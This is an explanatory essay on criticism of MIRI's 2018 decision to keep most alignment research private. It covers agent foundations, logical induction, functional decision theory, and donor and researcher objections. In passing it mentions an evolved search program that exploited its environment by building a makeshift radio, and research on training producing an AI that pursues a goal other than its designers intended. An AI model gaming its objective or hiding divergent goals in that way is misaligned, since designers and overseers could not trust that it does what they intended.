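# Criticism of MIRI's secrecy about agent-foundations research

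## MIRI's research and its 2018 decision to keep results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history it worked mainly on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. People who shared MIRI's worries about advanced AI, including donors and former staff, criticized the decision.

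Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival, began a theoretical research programme called agent foundations in 2013, and moved its main effort to engineering-heavy projects between 2017 and 2020.

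MIRI has since changed course again and now tries to persuade policymakers to halt the development of ever more general AI. In *Technical Governance*, MIRI's staff call alignment research "a fairly small part" of what they do. MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that it and its agent-foundations researchers were parting ways. Its technical governance team still publishes, with six workshop papers in mid-2026 according to *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026). The argument over secrecy therefore concerns research that MIRI has largely stopped doing.

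### The 2014 agenda and "deconfusion"

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and model itself. MIRI released its agenda for this work in December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Six supporting papers cover the main problem areas in more detail. MIRI named the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda that dealt more directly with machine learning.

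*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that early versions will contain mistakes.

Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing alone could not answer these questions. In one experiment they cited, a search program given the task of making an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features its designers thought relevant would not have revealed this trick. For systems more capable than their makers, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and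 a precise account of why that system should be expected to solve it. Work on the statement could begin at once, though the account had to wait until such systems existed.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence a theoretical foundation like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the tree of possible continuations and work backwards through it. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

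MIRI's researchers also limited themselves to tools that would help people design aligned systems, rather than intelligent systems in general. This rule determined which problems they chose, but the results might still have other uses. Shannon's game trees, for example, became practical tools for computer chess.

Three pieces of the work recur in the dispute. Logical induction, from 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Functional decision theory is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts its output. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. In 2018, MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski used embedded agency to recast the whole agenda as several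 approaches to one problem.

MIRI wanted "deconfusion" from these results and did not expect engineers to build an AI out of them. Soares, by then its executive director, explained the word in MIRI's *2018 Update* as the ability to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He used infinity as an example. A ten-year-old, like the best mathematicians of 1700, gets confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Learning the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out lets a student avoid this confusion, even one who is nowhere near as good a mathematician as Cantor. Logical induction excited Soares for a similar reason, because he and his colleagues could now write down a theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, which they could not do a few years earlier.

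This kind of progress is hard to see from outside. Soares conceded that for the time being people would have to recognise it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Any decision about which arguments outsiders could read therefore mattered more.

### Caution before 2018

In December 2018, a donor who publishes yearly reviews of AI safety organisations wrote that MIRI had decided against publishing something for similar reasons at least once before, in 2010. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten it. This is one person's report about an unidentified result. It is some evidence that MIRI withheld work before it had a policy of doing so, but it doesn't show whether the caution was sensible.

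The better-known case is logical induction. A supporter defending MIRI's secrecy wrote that it had spent almost six months figuring out whether to disclose the result, and took this as a sign that the later policy continued an old habit formed around real findings. Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018) supports part of this. He noticed the central idea while walking to work in February 2016, and by the end of that day he and Jessica Taylor had the core of the method. He and his colleagues then spent six months making the theory clean. "Over much of this time", he adds, they were still unsure whether they wanted to make it public. The six months therefore went mainly to ordinary work on the theory, while the question of publication remained unresolved for much of that period.

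Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in a passage quoted in Soares's 2018 announcement that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only moderate mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and she considered that an even more extreme example. Salamon was writing as an admirer, and her point was that such behaviour looks odd to anyone who lacks the concept of deconfusion.

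MIRI introduced its first standing restriction in the spring of 2017. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said the institute would explore some new research directions and keep that work private at least until late in the year. MIRI was unsure how far the work might overlap with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. It also wanted to spare its researchers from considering whether publication was safe each time they found something. MIRI planned to reconsider in the autumn, but the practice spread instead. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) said the institute had since early 2017 been "increasingly adopting" a policy of not disclosing many of its results.

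### The policy and its stated reasons

On 22 November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI was making most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results that its staff discovered would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and such a decision would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside". This reversed the usual practice of publishing unless there is a reason to hold back. Soares set no timetable for releases and warned that delays might be very long. He also wanted to keep the option of sharing a finding with only some groups, such as another closed safety team.

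The policy was unusual enough that Axios covered it in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The article included a reaction from Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, which had said in its own charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Clark thought MIRI's step was useful, if only because it would give the community data about the consequences.

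One of Soares's reasons was that a deep insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. His other reasons were mostly practical, though one, letting researchers think freely, came partly from the same worry.

The first reason was urgency. MIRI regarded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, as a likely cause of catastrophe, and in 2017 its research staff had raised their estimates of the chance that someone would build it before 2035. Soares also believed that some confusions could be cleared up only after others, so adding people would not necessarily speed up the work. He thought that a large majority of the research people were doing out of concern about AGI already served outreach or field-building, and that MIRI did better to work directly on the central problems.

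Another reason was that staff who were writing papers, or defending their intuitions to a wide audience, were not making new progress. A year and a half earlier, in its 2017 strategy post, MIRI had acknowledged that writing up results takes researchers' time, but said that the benefits of the writing and the papers would often outweigh this. Soares did not directly explain the change, but he did say that outreach now seemed less like MIRI's comparative advantage and that money had become less of a constraint, both of which make papers less valuable to an organisation.

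A third reason was focus. Soares argued that people who work in isolation can develop a new way of looking at a problem without constantly translating it into the language others use, and he compared this with start-ups that work in secret. He gave more weight to researchers' reports that they thought more freely in closed rooms, where they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. He did not consider the gain in focus a major reason on its own.

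Finally, Soares doubted that early results were much use to anyone else. He compared them to the hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares said he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it had written them, and he concluded that they were not losing much. He made an exception for the few outside researchers working on the same confusions, for whom losing the collaboration was "a real cost". He also listed several other drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial.

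These reasons do not all support the same rule. Haste and the burden of exposition are reasons to write fewer polished papers, but a busy group can still post rough notes. The limited use of half-formed ideas is a reason not to promote them, but it does not justify withholding them. Focus does require privacy, at least while the thinking is going on. Only the worry about capabilities could justify keeping a finished, readable result private for years, and MIRI's staff seem to remember it as the main motive. When a reader commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) asked for at least an outline of the withheld projects, an employee replied that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years before for fear of speeding progress towards superintelligence.

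### Two bodies of research under one policy

The announcement covered both agent foundations, which MIRI continued, and the new directions from 2017, which grew out of ideas from each of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Critics and defenders have not always distinguished between the two.

The most ambitious new direction was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure behind almost all modern machine learning. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong a network's output is, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network usually works, but it is usually very hard to interpret. MIRI hoped for a method that people could understand from the start. Its researchers also looked for parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and ran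 software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computational environment. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and in 2018 they hired the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett.

Soares said that this research would not be used to sort pictures of cats any time soon and was not meant to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, but he wanted foundations as broadly applicable as gradient descent. He was referring to these projects when he wrote that MIRI would not distribute "the technical details of this work anytime soon".

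In its review of 2018, MIRI described nondisclosure as a policy for "our research overall", and its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) confirmed that the policy also covered most of its other programmes. MIRI researchers still published some agent-foundations work. Garrabrant and Demski published "Embedded Agency" in 2018, and their colleagues published many shorter technical posts. In 2020 MIRI pointed to two new mathematical frameworks, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. But a larger share of research stayed private in 2018 than Garrabrant had expected, and MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

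Garrabrant, who scored research progress each year, had predicted "modest" progress for 2018, a 3 on a scale of 5, on the question of how an agent can model a world that contains it. He gave the published work a 1. MIRI cautioned that such scores did not reflect its view of its overall progress, so readers could not tell whether the research had gone badly or had gone unpublished.

Soares called the new directions "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and advised anyone unimpressed by logical induction to expect little from them. While working mainly on the new projects, he came across a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI's review of 2018 still listed it as forthcoming.

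Conclusions about MIRI's agent-foundations research do not simply carry over to its attempt to replace gradient descent, or vice versa. MIRI published its work on logical induction. If logical induction is useless for building AI, that is a good argument that MIRI had no need to hesitate over publishing it, and a fair argument that the same is true of unpublished theorems of the same type. It is a much weaker argument about the attempt to replace gradient descent, where success would have meant a working general method. The outcome of that attempt is equally poor evidence about agent foundations. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

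### Two objections

Critics made two distinct complaints about the policy. The first was that results such as logical induction and functional decision theory are so far from working AI that hiding work of this kind protects nobody. The second was that secrecy deprived MIRI of feedback it needed, left donors and outside researchers without the means to judge its work, and harmed the culture inside the organisation.

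Either complaint can be right without the other. If the results were harmless, keeping them private did not improve safety, but it may also have done little harm, since few outsiders had been reading the papers closely. Even if some results were dangerous, secrecy still harmed feedback and culture, and MIRI would have had to show that the protection was worth that harm.

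## The argument that the results are of little use for building AI

Whether secrecy about results like logical induction protects anyone depends on what an engineer could do with them. Logical induction comes with an algorithm, so it is closer to something a programmer could run than functional decision theory or embedded agency.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory works well for a coin toss you haven't seen, but it deals badly with mathematics you haven't worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before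 doing any calculation. A person who hasn't computed the digit would put the chance at about one in ten, which the theory doesn't allow.

Garrabrant and colleagues pictured a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents a probability of 30%. A slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders look at the prices and place orders, which the reasoner must fill at the prices it has posted.

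A trader "exploits" this market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never pass some fixed amount. Winnings and losses are "possible" if they would result from an assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can work out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

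Suppose the market prices a long series of claims at 0.50 each, and only one in ten is true. The claims might be "the nth digit of π is a 7" for digits too remote to compute in time. A trader that sells one share of each claim receives 0.50 and pays out 0.10 on average, for an expected profit of 0.40 per share. To keep its possible losses bounded, the trader must limit how many unsettled claims it has sold at once, but it can sell new ones indefinitely as proofs settle the old ones. A logical inductor's prices must not allow unlimited profit at bounded risk, so the price has to fall. Selling remains profitable on average until the price reaches 0.10, and below that buying becomes profitable instead. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explained the π example in the same way, with a bookmaker who keeps betting on more digits.

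The reasoner has then learned a statistical regularity that it cannot prove. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the post announcing the result, gives another example, a hypothetical mathematician like Ramanujan whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor would learn to assign his new conjectures high probabilities well before it could check them.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner is possible by constructing one. Their algorithm lists every efficient trading program, caps the losses of each, and combines them into one giant trader, giving less weight to programs further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too. The algorithm then finds prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. Those amounts add up to less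 than $1 over all time, so the giant trader never exploits the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

Suitable prices always exist because every trader has to respond to prices smoothly. If a trader could buy the statement "my price today is below 0.50" whenever its price was below 0.50 and sell it otherwise, it would trade at every price, so no price would be suitable. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

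Those prices are hard to find. The algorithm tries candidate lists of prices one at a time and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the statements in the day's trades. For thirty statements, that means checking more than a billion combinations per list. Garrabrant and colleagues gave no running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They proved that no computable formula gives the time any logical inductor will take to bring the price of each provable statement close to 1 and keep it there. Such a formula would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which logicians have shown is impossible in general.

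*Logical Induction* calls its own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and cannot choose which questions deserve more of it. *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, explains that "computable" here refers to a hypothetical computer with no fixed limit on memory or time. Anyone who wanted to use logical induction in a product would first have to invent an efficient approximation, and the paper gives little guidance on how to do that.

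### Functional decision theory and embedded agency

The standard test case for functional decision theory is Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

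Many philosophers would take both boxes. The money is already there or it isn't, and in either case the second box adds $1,000. A functional decision theorist answers that the predictor modelled the same decision procedure you are now using, so you should choose as if you were setting the prediction along with the act:

- Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
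- Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Functional decision theory can rank the options in Newcomb's problem only because the problem states how accurate the predictor is and why. The accuracy matters because the ranking reverses below 50.05%. The reason for the accuracy matters because not every correlation gives an agent a reason to act. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of language models, includes a question about a gene that causes both heart attacks and late waking. Late risers would then have more heart attacks, but setting an alarm wouldn't prevent them. In the data, that correlation could look just like the one between an agent's choice and the predictor's forecast. The agent has to find out which correlations depend on its own decision procedure, and functional decision theory contains no method for learning this. Machine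 learning consists largely of learning models from data, so the theory can be applied only after most of the engineer's work is done.

Embedded agency is mostly a set of problems. A chess program can store the whole position, and no move on the board can alter the program's code. An AI acting in the world has neither advantage, because the world is too large to store and contains the computer the AI runs on. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares wrote that some alignment difficulties seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but that he could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who thinks spirits fill the forest is somehow reasoning about the real world, while a program with a perfect model of a chessboard is not. Explaining the difference would be the kind of progress MIRI wanted, but it would not by itself give anyone a better chess program.

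### The steps of the argument

The case against hiding such work has four steps:

1. MIRI's published results describe ideal reasoners or state problems. They do not include methods that run well on real computers.
2. People who build powerful AI need methods of that sort, and they do not use MIRI's results.
3. Further results of the same kind would be just as useless to them.
4. Keeping those results private therefore prevents no harm, and MIRI should publish them unless secrecy brings some other benefit.

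People on MIRI's side supplied the first two steps of this argument. Anna Salamon, defending the institute, said that logical induction had involved "no practical engineering at all". Soares wrote in MIRI's 2018 update that machine-learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction or functional decision theory", and added that they were not supposed to. He used this to support secrecy, arguing that if hardly anyone can use the work, hardly anyone loses by not seeing it. But if the work has little practical use, publishing it does less harm as well as less good, so choosing between publication and secrecy requires a further premise.

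Critics have rarely put all four steps of the argument together. Nobody did so in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong. The closest was a commenter who wanted MIRI to post its rough notes, but only once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe, which leaves open whether some might be dangerous. Other sceptics, such as Daniel Dewey in his 2017 review for a grant-maker, doubted the research without objecting to its secrecy. One early contributor to agent foundations later described it as an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems now in development, but he was warning against overselling the field and did not discuss secrecy.

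### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI's reply addresses the third step. Soares argued that nobody can tell in advance which other ideas an insight will make possible, and he offered two analogies.

Soares thought that MIRI should distribute its insights as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which is a way of keeping track of rounding errors. An ordinary square-root function takes one number and returns one number. The interval version takes a lower and an upper bound and returns two bounds, so an input between 1.99 and 2.01 gives a result between about 1.410 and 1.418. People use it when they need to be certain that the error is no larger than they think. It does not make calculations any faster, so its discovery did not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends.

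Probability theory gives reason to worry that results with no direct use in building AI could still advance it. The theory alone does not let you sort pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning. A similar insight might help capabilities researchers years later in a way nobody could have foreseen. Soares described many insights related to alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and he thought this justified caution about releasing them.

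Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, may be a closer parallel. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1944 from conditions on consistent choice, without machines in mind. It arguably helped make "reward" a meaningful quantity for programs that learn by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues compared their trading criterion to the criterion that supports expected utility theory.

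These examples show that abstract work can contribute to practical AI, but not how often it does. People remember the mathematics that later became useful and forget the much larger amount that never did, so a few famous successes are a poor guide to the odds for a new theorem. Soares could answer that even a small chance matters if the possible harm is a catastrophe, but that would apply to almost any piece of mathematics, and MIRI would still need some reason to think its own results more dangerous than other people's. Its best reason was the subject matter, since a theory of how to reason well with limited computing power is at least about what AI developers are trying to build.

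The timescale also poses a problem for MIRI's case for secrecy. Mathematicians were working on probability more than three centuries before anyone had a neural network that recognised cats. MIRI wanted to hurry because AGI might arrive soon, but an insight that takes decades to influence capabilities does no damage if AGI comes first. Soares accepted this. He wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's work was less likely to become a relevant influence on capabilities, and most of its value would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. He did not think this was enough to change the policy, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how long AGI would take and he would not commit to a course that was safe only if AGI was near.

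One commenter on Bensinger's post considered the possibility that AGI needs no new fundamental insights. Research on aligning systems built with existing methods might then be safe to share, and the commenter asked whether someone could consistently support sharing it while treating deeper insights into intelligence with caution. This seems consistent, since the two kinds of research carry different risks. It would also have let MIRI sort its results by the kind of AI they might help to build.

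Events since 2018 look more like the case that Soares conceded. AI developers have made most of their gains by scaling up and refining deep learning, without a theory of logical uncertainty or a new account of rational choice. This makes it harder to justify withholding agent-foundations results today on the grounds that they could advance AI capabilities. It is weaker evidence that Soares was wrong in 2018, when he had to allow for the possibility that progress would depend on new ideas.

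### What machine learning has done with the results

No well-known machine-learning method in 2026 is built on logical induction or functional decision theory, although MIRI suggested in a 2016 announcement how logical induction might lead to one. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction describes an ideal method for predicting data, but no computer can carry it out in full. According to MIRI, the theory still gave rise to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and work well in practice. MIRI thought that the differences between Solomonoff's theory and logical induction pointed towards new ensemble methods for uncertainty about logic.

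*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) uses Solomonoff's theory to interpret existing language models. An abstract ideal can evidently become relevant to working systems some sixty years after its publication, but a later interpretation is not evidence that the theory helped anyone build them.

Researchers also use Newcomb's problem and similar problems to test language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two models are by counting how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about these problems. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. One question concerns exact copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Functional decision theory was designed for situations like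 this, which are less far-fetched now that companies run many copies of the same model. Still, measuring how models reason about these problems does not show anyone how to build a better model.

The record supports the critics' first two steps. It supports the third less well, because MIRI chose what to publish and may have withheld whatever looked most dangerous, so the published work may not be representative of the rest. Some of the withheld work also came from the new research directions, to which the comparison with logical induction hardly applies. And outsiders could not have used results they never saw, so the lack of any use is not evidence of what they would have done with them.

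This selection matters only to the extent that MIRI could tell dangerous results from harmless ones. By Salamon's account, MIRI worried about both logical induction and timeless decision theory, and neither has since become a tool for building AI. If MIRI was that cautious, it probably held back many harmless results along with any dangerous ones. Ten years is a short time to test a theory's usefulness by the standard of probability theory, but it is a large part of the period that MIRI thought mattered.

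### Help for alignment without help for capabilities

If MIRI's results are too remote from practice to help anyone build AI, they may also be too remote to help anyone align it. A critic who wants them published for safety's sake therefore has to show that they would help alignment more than capabilities. Publication could have other benefits, such as letting outsiders check the work, but those don't show that the theorems themselves would make AI safer.

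In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares argued that people could reach AGI without coherent concepts of optimisation or of aiming a system at a goal. Evolution had produced human intelligence without such concepts, and engineers could also get there by trial and error. But he thought aligning the result would take precision that existing concepts could not support. If he is right, MIRI's insights are necessary for making AI safe but not for building it. This does not show that they are of little use for building it, because the insights could still save builders years of work.

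MIRI gave a more concrete example in 2016. Suppose an AI is learning what a person wants by watching them play chess, and the person makes an unforced losing move. The AI should not conclude that the person wanted to lose. But the usual approach treated people as ideal reasoners who see every consequence of their beliefs, which leaves little room for mistakes. A logical inductor is a formal model of a reasoner who has not yet worked everything out, so it might help researchers describe what the AI ought to infer. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, but that does not matter for this purpose because researchers can use the definition without running the program.

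The advantage shrinks as the work gets closer to a real system. An AI that learned people's goals in this way would need a fast approximation of how limited reasoners think. The same approximation might help it predict customers or opponents, or reason better about mathematics, which would make it a capabilities advance too. The critics' asymmetry is therefore more believable for definitions and theorems without an efficient algorithm, such as logical induction as MIRI published it, than for the practical methods needed before the theory could make any actual AI safer.

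## What donors and outside researchers could no longer judge

A theorem that gives nobody the means to build AI can still be mistaken or beside the point, and someone has to check. MIRI expected its policy to make checking harder. In the 2018 announcement, MIRI listed five costs:

- Hiring would be harder, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with possible recruits.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
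- Visitors and outside researchers would see less of the work and give less feedback on it.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping research private would take effort and carry social costs.

MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing other people down. It expected the other drawbacks to take full effect, and said such drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. Still, it forecast a "significant net speed-up" in its own research.

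### A donor who stopped giving

A donor who writes under the name Larks has reviewed AI safety organisations for other donors every year since 2016. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a blog post for people who wanted to give without doing research, sent readers to Larks for advice on AI safety.

Larks compared what each organisation had produced during the year with its budget. He focused on research papers, partly because they are easier to measure than outreach. He judged how urgently an organisation needed money by comparing its reserves with its next budget. He had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on the staff and had donated for many years.

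In December 2018 Larks reported that MIRI planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and had published "essentially nothing" in 2018. He listed some exceptions, including the "Embedded Agency" posts, which he thought explained the problems well but contained little new to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

Larks accepted that some research might be too dangerous to publish, and that researchers who had to publish everything might avoid topics that somebody needed to study. But a donor sees the same silence whether MIRI has made a dangerous discovery, has failed to produce anything publishable, enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or is hiding wrongdoing. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least thought their work was important, though talented teams have spent years in isolation on pointless projects.

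Secrecy leaves funders with two bad options. If they pay anyone who says their work is vital and must stay secret, charlatans can exploit them. If they refuse, they give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous information to get funding. Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. Small donors would have to trust the major donors' judgement, but someone with the power to withhold money would have seen the research. Larks said that if MIRI had such an arrangement, he had not been told about it.

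Larks wrote his conclusions in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own first. He called MIRI's past work groundbreaking but said he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI that year, mainly because of its lack of disclosure. He also mentioned its large budget and reserves. He planned to give to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

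MIRI's staff published more in 2019. They contributed to a paper, which Larks called excellent, on how training can produce an AI that pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Larks still declined to give to MIRI, in almost the same words as before. He planned to support the same two organisations, the research group Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to smaller projects.

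A MIRI-funded researcher agreed that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output, but did not think a secrecy policy should disqualify it. A charity with high overheads can still do more good per dollar than a leaner one, and MIRI's public research might likewise justify its whole budget. This is a fair point by Larks's own method, though it set MIRI a high standard. According to his figures, MIRI spent $6 million in 2019 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI spent $2 million, so MIRI's public research had to be worth three times as much as the Center's.

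The same researcher published nearly everything except undeveloped early ideas, and dropped any line of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk. Soares had rejected this approach for MIRI because he feared that researchers who kept to ideas they could safely share would miss most of the deep ones.

MIRI did not run short of money after losing Larks's support. Its spending grew by 60% in the year after the announcement, from $3.75 million in 2018. MIRI (2019) said that "huge donor support" had helped it double its research team in two years. It had added eight research staff, with a ninth about to start, and had aimed for about ten. A year later, MIRI described its funding as good and ran no winter fundraiser (MIRI 2020).

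The predicted harm to fundraising and recruitment is therefore hard to see in the totals, although nobody knows who else would have donated or applied if the research had been public. MIRI also tried to offset the harm, partly through workshops for computer scientists that led to some of its hires. Healthy finances would not have reassured Larks, who thought large reserves made any charity riskier to support because it had less need to convince donors of its value.

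### How much outsiders had checked before

A supporter who had recommended donating to MIRI for years replied to the 2019 review that secrecy had not removed much scrutiny, because MIRI's work had received little when it was public. Most academics and companies had ignored it. MIRI had written up a batch of formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field sprang up around them, and hardly anyone read or built on them. Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and a few others had engaged with the research, but Christiano and Dai had mostly said they did not see why it would work. The supporter doubted that further access would have led them to prove that it couldn't work.

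The supporter had never relied on outside experts to check the research. MIRI's leaders had recognised early that AI might threaten human survival, and their general reasoning seemed sound, so the supporter expected them to be sensible about technical questions too.

Yet the supporter had also depended on MIRI's publications. The supporter first understood MIRI's technical work as a whole after "Embedded Agency" came out. MIRI's annual reports and its few explicit results were the main way to follow the research's progress, and the supporter wanted MIRI to keep writing up at least a few clear results.

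The supporter also found it funny that Larks suspected MIRI of having no good research and, in the next paragraph, complained that it was hiding the field's best work. The two concerns are consistent, because someone who cannot see the research has to allow for both possibilities, and either would be bad for donors or for the field.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had examined MIRI's work in some depth while that work was public. In 2016 it asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers for their opinions on five agent-foundations papers. It tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, though some advisers thought versions of it could be valuable. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, Larks called the verdict "somewhat equivocal", since Open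 Philanthropy had many criticisms but still gave MIRI $500,000.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts about agent foundations in 2017. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming the theory matured and researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other methods, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, to make the theory largely unnecessary. He had found no case where a complete theoretical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, either.

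The lack of advocates could mean that the research was unpromising, or that outsiders had misunderstood it. Based on the 2016 reviews, Dewey doubted that misunderstanding was the main reason for the reviewers' low opinion. They had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had found parts of the work novel and impressive.

Dewey reached the opposite conclusion about MIRI's decision theory. Few philosophers had taken it up, but he believed it was a significant advance, largely because of his conversations with a very small number who had evaluated it seriously. He attributed the wider lack of interest to social factors and poor communication. He could treat the two cases differently only because the people he consulted had been able to study the work.

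Like MIRI's supporter, he also relied on trust. After five years of conversations with MIRI's staff, he thought it would be wrong to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own. He therefore favoured giving MIRI enough funding to stay about the same size, partly so that other AI researchers would come across its work and might become advocates. The hope of reaching other researchers is a much weaker reason to fund research that stays private.

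A single good paper could apparently matter a great deal to a large funder, even though MIRI's supporter said that outsiders checked little of its work in the open years. A commenter on the 2019 review recalled that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper, which MIRI had hesitated to release. The supporter agreed, adding that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier work. These are recollections, and other considerations may have played a part.

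### Newcomers and duplicated work

In the comments on Bensinger's 2018 post, Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI's list of secrecy's drawbacks left out people who had not yet entered the field. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of those who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would read its existing work to find out whether they had the ability, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. MIRI's workshops could reach some of these people, but only after they had become interested.

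A commenter called TurnTrout planned to write a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world. He wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he understood the reasons for MIRI's secrecy policy and thought it might be beneficial. MIRI had anticipated that the longer it held a finding back, the more likely someone else was to spend time rediscovering it.

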